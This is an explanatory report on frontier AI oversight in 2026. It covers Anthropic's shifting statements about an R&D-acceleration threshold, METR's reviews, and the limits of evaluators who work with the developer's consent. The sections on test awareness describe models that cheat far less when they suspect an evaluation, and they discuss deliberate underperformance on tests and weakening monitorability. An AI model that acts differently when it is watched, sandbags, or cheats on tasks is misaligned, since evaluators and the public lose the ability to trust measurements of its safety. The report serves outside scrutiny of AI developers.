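Anthropic's statements about its twofold threshold changed within three months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Public risk report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
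| August | Private version of the report | Just under 2 at the centre, possibly above |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Filing for its share sale | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 |
| 10 November | Amended filing | Threshold met, on expected progress |

Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the private August version. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that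 the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In the amended filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, since it covers both observed and expected acceleration. But nobody outside the company can check its expectations until the models arrive, and Cotra thinks METR's report suggests that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

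A benchmark analysis with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot determine whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03. A policy with a numerical threshold should therefore specify which part of the interval to compare with the threshold. If the threshold is meant as an early warning, the upper end is the sensible choice, and Anthropic would have had to act sooner under that rule.

### Models that suspect a test

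Another problem with testing a model's behaviour is that the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

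Anthropic's own figure, which uses a stricter measure, is 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it treated the situation as a test, and a judge model scored whether this had affected a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

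*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how models behave when told they are being tested. The task gave the model an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used an unusual task, so the numbers are tentative.

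Suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs when it suspects a test and in 34% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 80% of test runs. Its measured cheating rate would be 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%, or about 12%. If it never suspected a test in ordinary use, its rate there would be 34%, almost three times as high.

This makes it hard to base a claim of low risk on good behaviour. On 20 October, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report, which covered misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

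The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, so evaluators need to be able to detect that.

### Unreleased models and short deadlines

Companies use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can test them, and some of these models may never be released. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is therefore not an adequate way to manage risk. California's law addresses part of the problem by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

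Even when outsiders get access before release, they have little time. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1, which was enough for a few evaluations, including open-ended research and speeding up the training of a small language model. METR therefore relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had few ways to find out whether those scores were wrong. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

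Longer reviews, by contrast, can be out of date by the time they are published. METR's review of Anthropic's report on automated research came out on 5 November but covered models as of 15 July. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would have doubled in those 113 days.

### Relying on evaluators whom the developer lets in

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who see that information can publish their conclusions and reasoning instead. Anthropic says these evaluators should have the right expertise, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

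Inside access has led to findings that outsiders couldn't have made. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both teams found new vulnerabilities. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, and after its May review it expected the company to revise the February report. Five days after METR's November assessment, Anthropic stated that the threshold had been met, where it had earlier written "may imminently meet." The timing suggests the assessment had some effect, though Anthropic may already have been planning the change.

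Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company and too small, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. One member of the team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work.

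METR doesn't need Anthropic's business, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it can't see anything without Anthropic's permission, and it acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions under the new arrangement. METR's main protection is its right to disclose that a company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. Readers can then tell how much they are taking on trust, which varies a great deal. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld little that mattered to the conclusions, with a few exceptions noted in the text. In November,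 however, Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence.

An evaluator working on these terms is well placed to correct a company that is careless or too optimistic about its own models. It is much less useful against a company that wants to hide something, because the company can narrow or end its access. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers the unredacted evidence without the company's consent.
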